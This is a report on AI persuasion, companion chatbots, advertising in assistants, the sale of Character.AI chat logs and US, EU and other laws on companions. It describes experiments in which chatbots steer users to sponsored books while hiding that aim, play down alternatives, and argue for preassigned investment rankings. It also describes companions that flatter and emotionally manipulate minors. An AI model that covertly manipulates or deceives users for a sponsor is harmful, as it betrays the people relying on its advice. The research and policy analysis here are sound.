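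Tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people considered a fictional city's flood defences and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts' advice. In some versions, the assistant said it would explain things using the person's job, studies or hobbies. The plain, neutral version was the most persuasive, and tailoring reduced the effect unless the assistant also adopted a warm tone. People may have found it odd to hear about flood barriers through analogies with their hobby, and a chatbot that tailored its arguments less openly might have avoided that reaction.

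### What months of intimate chat could add

Almost all these experiments used short profiles. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected to the study by Hackenburg and Margetts, arguing that simple demographic facts were too crude and that rich psychological traits might have worked. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain such facts, unlike personality scores. But they agreed that their result did not rule out better targeting with richer data.

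The owner of a companion app can know much more about a person than a political party with a voter file. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year may have told it whom they trust, what they are ashamed of and which arguments with their father they still think about. The chatbot could also learn from its own attempts to persuade them. *MERIT* (2026), a design for persuading the same person over several years, stores information that a list of demographic facts lacks: past conversations, the person's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked and how the person makes concessions.

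Demographic profiles therefore contain too little information to test whether a companion could use what it knows about someone to change their politics. It is also uncertain whether richer data would work. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models try to persuade simulated clients, access to a client's full profile made persuasion significantly more successful. But a model judged the conversations and no real person was persuaded, so the result may show only that a character built from a profile responds to arguments that refer to it.

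In the closest experiment with people, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third received no personal information. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance.

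There were some hints that memory had an effect. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (d = 0.17), and the amount they disclosed grew a little faster from day to day. If that faster growth continued, a chatbot with a memory would gradually collect a better profile of its user. However, Akbulut and colleagues treated these results as exploratory, and with so many outcomes, a few such differences could arise by chance. The chatbot was also giving advice that people had asked for, and persuading them to accept it is easier than changing a political opinion they already hold. In the month-long UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory did not make a chatbot more likeable or engaging.

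A companion may gain more persuasive power from the trust built over months of chat than from the facts it learns about the user. All the persuaders in the contest were strangers to the people they persuaded, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that political text messages can be unusually effective when they come from friends. An experiment could separate the effects of trust and knowledge by recruiting people who have used a companion for a year. Some would discuss a policy with their usual companion, with its memory of them switched on or off. Others would talk to an unfamiliar chatbot with or without the same memories. If the familiar companion persuaded better even without its memory, trust would be the more likely cause. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, and it would need careful safeguards because some participants would be arguing about politics with something they regard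 as a partner.

### How long the effects last

Part of the effect lasts for at least a month. In the 2025 experiments, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original change when the researchers contacted them again. Anyone who had changed their answer only to please the researchers would have had little reason to repeat it by then.

In a longer follow-up to the contest, in September 2026, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, typically ten months after their conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect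 on how much of it participants donated.

A single conversation is therefore a poor way to change someone's politics permanently, although a shift that lasts two weeks would be enough if the conversation took place in the two weeks before an election. A companion can also return to a subject many times. No one knows whether repeated conversations renew the effect, add to it or eventually annoy people, and the answer matters more for companions than for a campaign that reaches a voter once.

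### The cost of persuading one person

A chatbot that is highly persuasive in an experiment is of little use to a campaign if few people want to talk to it. Participants in the contest spent a median of 14 minutes in each political conversation, but they were being paid, and most people may not talk for that long otherwise. Across digital media, audience size varies far more than persuasiveness, so a weak advertisement with a huge audience can persuade more people than a very persuasive chatbot with a small one.

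A rough calculation shows how much attention matters:

cost per person persuaded = cost of one conversation ÷ share of people whose view it changes

A campaign that paid people £12 an hour, about what the contest paid, to chat for 14 minutes would spend £2.80 per conversation, plus a few pence for computing. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI won over an extra 13.6% of people when the topic was the minimum wage and an extra 20.3% when it was immigration. At those rates, each new supporter would cost about £21 and £14 respectively. If the effect then faded as much as it did in the contest, each supporter who remained many months later would have cost about £90 to £140.

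This estimate combines results from different countries and issues, so it gives only the order of magnitude. It also covers opinions, not votes. Argyle and colleagues found that their messages made people more willing to vote for a candidate who shared the new position, by about as much as their attitudes had shifted, but the candidate was hypothetical and had no party label. In a real election, most voters also have a party they usually support.

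Paying an ordinary person £12 an hour to do the persuading would double the cost of each conversation and, judging by the contest, achieve little more than a third of the AI's effect. Nearly all the cost of AI persuasion in this example comes from getting someone to listen. A chatbot that people already talk to every day doesn't have that cost, so if the computing costs 5 pence per conversation, each new supporter costs between 25 and 37 pence at first.

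The cheapest persuasion would therefore come from the companies that run popular chatbots, or from anyone who could influence what those chatbots say. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point. Even if every party could buy access to the same AI, its suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company that did this secretly would risk losing its users' trust if they found out. Campaigns have reportedly started using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, so there should soon be evidence on how many people reply.

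### Persuasion that helps people

The same abilities can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction persisted at a follow-up two months later. A chatbot is well suited to this task because it can answer the specific evidence that convinced someone, however obscure, which a friend or relative usually can't do. But a 2026 paper by Costello and others reports that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The technique's value therefore depends on whether the chatbot's operator wants it to tell the truth and checks that it does.

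Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigners who can't afford professional canvassers. Since chatbots persuade with information, people may also come away knowing more. In the contest, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate. The fair comparison is with the leaflets, speeches and posts that people would otherwise have seen, which are often selective or misleading too.

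Argyle and colleagues tested whether AI could reduce political hostility by bringing opponents' views closer together. They asked people whether those who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect. Respect increased only after the conversations about schools, in which the chatbot often argued for tolerance. On immigration, people moved towards their opponents' position without thinking any better of them.

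## Selling and steering through a trusted chatbot

In most persuasion experiments, people talk once to a chatbot they have never used. ChatGPT, by contrast, advises many people on their relationships, remembers what they have told it and has carried advertising since February 2026. A chatbot in that position could be unusually good at selling, because its users already expect it to act in their interest. Experiments show that a chatbot can steer people's choices without most of them noticing, and that people feel closer to a chatbot after several days of use. But no published study appears to have tested whether a companion chatbot people have used for months persuades them better than an unfamiliar one.

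### Choosing a book from a chatbot with sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software marked a random fifth of the titles on offer as sponsored, so someone unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

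Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the mildest version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the others, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. They warned one group about this and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored". With another group, they told the chatbot to hide its aim.

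| How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the small gap could be due to chance. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to sell. The five models did not differ clearly, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

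The persuading chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every description and often linked them to tastes the user had mentioned. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and they rarely made outright false claims. But conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot played down the other books by adding caveats or describing them flatly. These are only associations, because the models chose their own tactics. If the tactics did cause the effect, shoppers would find it hard to protect themselves, because even those who check a chatbot's claims can't easily tell when it has described a book less favourably than it could have.

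People who saw the label and warning were 5.7 percentage points less likely to choose a sponsored book, but this difference could be due to chance. The reported standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment. Labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

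### What people noticed and whether they kept the book

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said no received a detection score of zero. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that really were sponsored. The average score for a group is therefore:

detection score = share who noticed bias × average accuracy of those who noticed

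When the persuading chatbot had no label, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and 80.1% of those correctly identified which books it was promoting. That means 17.9% of people did both. When the chatbot hid its aim, only 14.6% noticed any bias.

The score is harder to interpret for the group that saw labels, which scored only 35.1% although the word "Sponsored" was on the screen. Some people may have overlooked the label, but others probably saw it, still thought the advice was fair, and so scored zero because they reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues likewise suspect that people noticed the label but did not take it into account when they judged the recommendations.

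The researchers also tested how much people valued their choice by offering them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and made the offer again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuading chatbot and by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, but barely changed with the search page. Even in the persuasion groups, only about one in seven of the people who had first kept their book changed their minds.

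Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. But about two thirds of participants had preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most of them can't have wanted their book very much. The sponsored books were also a random selection, so on average they were as good as the rest. People lost little by being steered towards one, and had little reason to give it up when they found out. The experiment measures how far a chatbot can steer people, but not how much this harms them when the sponsored product is worse or more expensive.

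Chatbots will recommend more expensive products too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test, without real customers, in which most of 23 models, gently nudged by their instructions, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper also reports that a user's request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table also presents every option in the same format, which would make it harder for a chatbot to play down the alternatives.

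### Warmth, personal details and repeated use

A companion is usually warmer than a shopping assistant, knows more about the user and talks to them more often. Researchers have begun to test each feature's influence separately.

In the flood-defence experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding greetings, praise and emojis reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, and so did adding references to the person's job or hobbies. An assistant with both was about 4 points less persuasive than the plain one, but that difference could be due to chance.

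Neither feature had a detectable effect on what people decided. With each version of the chatbot, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the experts' proposed budget later rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. It is also weak evidence about companions, because a chatbot that says "Great question" is very different from one that has sent a user affectionate messages for months.

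Personal details had more effect in an experiment about investing. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 American investors rank the shares of three anonymised drug companies, discuss them with an AI, then rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the software had assigned in advance, whatever the investor's own view. When it linked its arguments to details such as the investor's income, age and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Investors who heard the personalised arguments also moved closer to the AI's ranking and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or more likely to be right.

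This is a much stronger result than most political experiments have found for personal profiles. One reason may be that income and age are relevant to an investment, whereas an analogy with someone's hobby adds nothing to an argument about flood barriers. However, people's stated likelihood of buying the share the AI favoured rose by about 17 points with or without tailoring. The experiment was also small, and nobody risked any money. It is still worth repeating, because Rahman and colleagues report that since June 2026 ChatGPT has let users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" to personalise its answers.

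In the five-day Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues, published in September 2026, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.19 standard deviations per session, whether or not it had any personal information about them. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so some of these changes may reflect people getting used to the study.

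On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the plain one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it intrusive when a chatbot seems familiar with them so early on. But the version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so the effect may have come from its instructions on how to personalise. The gap narrowed over the following days, particularly for the chatbot that had a summary of the person's questionnaire.

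By the end of the trial, people with the plain chatbot or the one with a memory had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire remained as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a human adviser. People also revealed slightly more personal details to the chatbot with a memory than to the plain one, about 3.3 per session compared with 3.0. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and people didn't feel their conversations were any more intimate.

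The chatbot in this trial never tried to sell anything. Growing closer to a chatbot could make people more open to a sales pitch, or make the pitch feel like a betrayal. The book experiment offers some support for the second possibility. When they learned about the sponsors, people who had used a chatbot became clearly less keen on their choice, while those who had used the search page hardly cared. A companion that promoted products openly might therefore lose its users' trust, which would give its owner a reason to hide the promotion.

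### Advertising in ChatGPT and other assistants

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, initially to logged-in American adults using the free version or the low-cost Go subscription. By the end of August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), or about a dollar for each of its more than one billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. It gives the number of countries with advertising as 83, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives 89.

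OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. Ads may appear below an answer, labelled and visually separated from it. People who don't want them can pay for a more expensive subscription or stay on the free version with fewer messages a day.

The system that chooses advertisements is separate from the one that writes answers, but it also processes the conversation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that it turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to find matching advertisements. A language model also interprets the chat and selects candidate advertisements. It infers what the user wants from several messages, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM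 Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

Advertisers then compete in an auction, in which they can pay per click or per thousand views. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In the usual version of such an auction, each advertisement gets a score:

score = bid × relevance

Each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. The highest score wins, but the winner pays only enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose someone asks about training for a marathon. A shoe shop bids $2 a click and has a relevance of 0.9, while a bank bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.5. The shop wins by 1.8 to 1.5 and pays 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or $1.67 a click. This suits a runner who needs shoes, but the same formula would favour a lender whose advertisement closely matched someone's fears about debt.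 The risk to users therefore depends heavily on which conversations OpenAI excludes from advertising.

OpenAI says it helps keep advertisements out of emotionally vulnerable or sensitive contexts by assessing whether a conversation is suitable (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). These contexts can be difficult to identify. A question about losing weight could come from someone comparing diet programmes or someone with an eating disorder, and WeightWatchers is one of the advertisers. Independent tests with both kinds of conversation could show how often the software misclassifies them.

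The promise of privacy also has limits. Advertisers don't see conversations, but they can give OpenAI hints about the contexts where they want their ads to appear. If OpenAI accepted a hint as narrow as "planning a divorce", the advertiser could guess that anyone who clicked the ad had been discussing divorce.

ChatGPT's ordinary advertisements are most like the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, which had little effect on people's choices. Sponsored Agents, a newer format that OpenAI began testing in September 2026, are closer to the persuading chatbot. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. People choose to open these conversations and can know that a business is paying for them, unlike most participants in the experiment. But knowing about sponsorship gave the labelled group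 little protection, and someone who has just asked ChatGPT for personal advice may extend some of their trust in it to the sponsored chatbot.

Google brought advertisements to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. Microsoft shows advertisements separately from its assistant's replies. Anthropic has promised that Claude will stay free of advertisements, including sponsored links beside conversations and product placements users haven't asked for, and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

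Meta uses people's chats with Meta AI to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on its apps, including Facebook and Instagram. It announced this in October 2025, with a start date of 16 December. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking might later see an advertisement for boots. Meta said it would not use chats about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation or political views in this way, and it initially left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The assistant doesn't have to promote anything in its answers, but a user who sees an advertisement days later in another app may not realise that it came from something they told a chatbot.

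### Recommendations that serve the user

Companies have a reasonable case for putting advertisements in chatbots. A chatbot can explain the trade-offs between products, point out misleading claims and help people who have only a vague idea of what they want. OpenAI argues that advertisements help people find products they might otherwise miss, and that the income pays for better free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT. This funding matters most to people who can't afford a subscription.

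There is limited evidence that people discover new products this way. The advertising analytics firm Triple Whale found that 93% of the people who visited the retailer Portland Leather through ChatGPT advertisements were new visitors. However, Triple Whale is one of OpenAI's measurement partners, and a shop that is new to someone isn't necessarily better for them. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page. But they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it, so there is no sign that the chatbots helped them choose better.

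Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from their commercial aims, or having independent auditors inspect a chatbot's instructions and behaviour. OpenAI says it already keeps its answers independent, but outsiders would need access to its instructions and logs to check this. In the experiment, about 27% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot listed those books first, and 61% did when it argued for them. Advertisers would presumably pay much more for the second approach, which could tempt companies to break a promise to keep answers independent.

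### Character.AI's chats in the bankruptcy sale

Records of users' conversations can also be valuable to a buyer. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it put its platform up for sale along with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the data also included IP addresses, location-related information and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some children had told the platform's "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. A buyer could use these records to identify vulnerable people directly, instead of inferring who is vulnerable from their shopping habits.

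The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal its investment strategy. The proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections and did not limit how it could use or pass on the data.

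In October, state attorneys general asked the court to deal with privacy and the protection of minors before any sale, as Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports. In late November, a week before the auction planned for 1 December, attorneys general of both main parties from 41 states and the District of Columbia formally opposed the terms. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and those written by minors. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also said the company had promised users it would never sell their data. They asked the court to reject the terms or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. Leaving out only the accounts registered to minors would not achieve this,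 because some people who wrote to the chatbots as children have probably turned 18 since. It would also leave about nine in ten of the American accounts in the sale.

The opening bid was worth less than 50 cents for each American account:

$10,000,000 ÷ 21,000,000 ≈ $0.48

That price covered the whole platform, so the chats alone must have been worth even less to the bidder. Legal risk may have lowered the price, and nobody has shown that old role-play conversations are much use for selling things. But the harm to a user could far exceed 50 cents, for example if their suicidal messages reached an unknown company.

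## What the law requires of companions and persuasion tools

The attorneys general who opposed the sale of Character.AI's chats relied on general state law and the company's promises. Most US state laws written specifically for AI companions had not yet taken effect. Those laws protect children far more than adults and deal mainly with friendship, romance and self-harm. Few rules anywhere limit how a chatbot may argue with adults or sell to them.

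### Twelve state laws

Twelve US states had passed laws on AI companions by 1 September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

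All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Some require this only at the start of a conversation, while others require reminders. Washington also requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age, a rule that several other states apply only to minors.

All twelve also require a protocol for noticing when someone expresses suicidal thoughts and referring them to help. Companies usually can't offer a chatbot in these states without one. Several states extend the protocol to problems such as eating disorders or violence towards others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for people in repeated or severe crisis, and Oregon calls for companies to base these on clinical best practice. The further steps are sensible because someone who keeps writing about suicide after receiving a hotline number needs more help than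 being given the number again.

Ten of the laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, add duties towards minors. Companies generally have to take "reasonable measures" to block sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for staying longer, and to give parents some control. These duties usually apply only to users the company knows, or has reason to believe, are under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of access to sexual content.

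Connecticut is stricter and prohibits a company from offering minors a companion if it can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company whose filters fail once in 10,000 messages might comply with the other states' laws but break this one. The California Legislature passed a similar ban, *AB 1064* (2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could end up keeping minors off these products altogether.

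Most people who use AI for company use general assistants, so how a law defines a companion matters as much as the duties it imposes. Five states cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. Most of the others cover chatbots with human-like features that can sustain a relationship. California covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", however the company markets them, so ChatGPT probably counts. CalMatters names OpenAI among the companies that could be liable under the state's newest law.

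### New York's ban for under-18s

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, goes much further than the disclosure law the state already had. From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer minors a chatbot that does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is human or alive, or has human emotions
2. implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
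3. gives personal opinions or makes emotional appeals
4. flatters the user or is sycophantic
5. raises the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what they wrote
6. uses health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
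9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help
11. puts engagement above its own safety guardrails
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

The law applies to almost any generative AI that holds a conversation. It exempts customer service, research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other subjects, and it exempts systems that businesses use internally.

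A company may offer these features only after checking that the user is an adult. An adult who declines the check should therefore get the restricted version too. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. Companies must offer more than one method of checking, including one that doesn't need government identification or that lets the user stay anonymous. They must normally delete the information straight after the check.

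Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If each flattering message counted as one, ten such messages could bring penalties of up to $250,000.

Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which helped write the bill, called it the strongest of its kind in the country (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum finds several of the categories broad or undefined, and says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). For example, a pupil who asks which of two opening paragraphs is better is arguably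 asking for a personal opinion, and a chatbot that asked a withdrawn teenager whether they were all right could break the fifth rule.

### California's laws of 2025 and 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) was the state's first law on companions, and some of its protections cover adults. If a reasonable person would mistake a chatbot for a human, the company must say that it is artificial. The company must also have a suicide protocol, publish the details and, from July 2027, report each year how often it referred users to crisis services. For users it knows to be minors, it must also take measures against sexual content and remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

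California named its second law after Adam Raine. It passed the state's Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces in full, combines rules about what a chatbot may do with rules about how a company checks its product. Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027:

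- **Age:** companies must use an age signal from the user's device or app store, or another legally recognised method, or else give every user the protections for children.
- **Crisis response:** if a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must tell a linked parent, provided this wouldn't endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line.
- **Default settings:** memory and push notifications are off, and use stops after one hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change this.
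- **Design:** companies must take reasonable measures to stop 14 kinds of conduct, including claims of emotion, romantic interest, excessive flattery, discouraging breaks and asking for purchases to keep a relationship going.
- **Advertising and data:** companies may not sell a child's data or use personal information from a chat to target advertisements. They may still show a labelled advertisement that matches an interest in a product expressed during the same session.

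The time limit applies to all of a company's companion chatbots combined, but a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot. If ChatGPT counts as a companion, using it for two hours of algebra homework could also use up the day's allowance.

Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must have an independent child safety audit by 2029. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032. Character.AI would have been exempt, and even the combined revenue of the 337 companion apps that Claypool counted was well below the threshold. Until then, the audits will therefore apply mainly to large companies with general assistants.

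Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, so guilt alone about leaving a companion that pressed them to stay would not be enough.

The law also deletes the 2025 duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminders. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July 2027. Children in California may therefore have fewer specific protections for six months than they do now, although the suicide protocol will still apply to everyone.

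### Claims for deaths and claims for deception

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let Sewell Setzer's mother pursue most of her claims against Character.AI and, at that stage, declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to slides on the case from George Mason University's Center for Assurance Research and Engineering (2026), Character.AI may be a product subject to product liability law. That classification would let families argue that the design was defective, as they might with a car. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

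The Raine family's case against OpenAI is still undecided. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the lawsuits that California's courts are handling together. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, these cases concern GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact, and a San Francisco court will oversee them. There were 33 by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, brought one of the newer cases. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

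On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite its products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it manipulated users to make them dependent. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

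A state that shows a company misled the public usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest question in the families' cases. Consumer law can also protect adults, because false claims about safety deceive them too. But it works best against claims a company has made. A company that openly sold a clingy, flattering companion and promised nothing about safety would be harder to accuse of deception, although a state could still argue that the product was unfair.

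OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also wants rules that apply to the whole industry. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. By comparison, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, so courts in nine states will consider similar claims and may disagree.

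A settlement could change products without a new law. Meta agreed to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and stop notifications during school hours when it settled with a coalition of states in August 2026, CalMatters reports. OpenAI might accept similar limits on memory or flattery, but nothing in the current lawsuits guarantees this.

### Federal inquiries and attempts to override the states

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices towards adults and children. The Record reports that in September 2025 the agency began reviewing how large technology companies protect children who use their chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test their companions and make money from them. The agency uses such reviews to gather information, and they are not accusations of lawbreaking.

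Congress has not passed a law like the states' laws. The best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages.

Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also told officials to draft a federal law that would override many state laws but exempt those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the companion laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress replaces them. The exemption for child safety gives states another reason to write their laws for minors, since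 rules that protect adults are more exposed to a challenge.

### The European Union, Britain, Australia and China

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation itself, and it protects adults as well as children. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

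Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Talking someone into self-harm would qualify, but keeping them in a conversation for another 82 seconds almost certainly would not. Harder cases include a companion that slowly persuades a lonely man to stop seeing his friends. Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, and a regulator would have to show that the chatbot, not something else in his life, had changed his behaviour.

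The EU also limits political microtargeting. Since October 2025, anyone who targets people with political advertising online has needed their explicit, separate consent, and may use only data collected from them. The rules also forbid profiling based on sensitive data such as religion, health or political opinions, and targeting people more than a year below voting age. A party that paid a companion app to promote its candidate using what a user had confided to it would probably break these rules. The rules wouldn't prevent a chatbot from making the same case to everyone without targeting.

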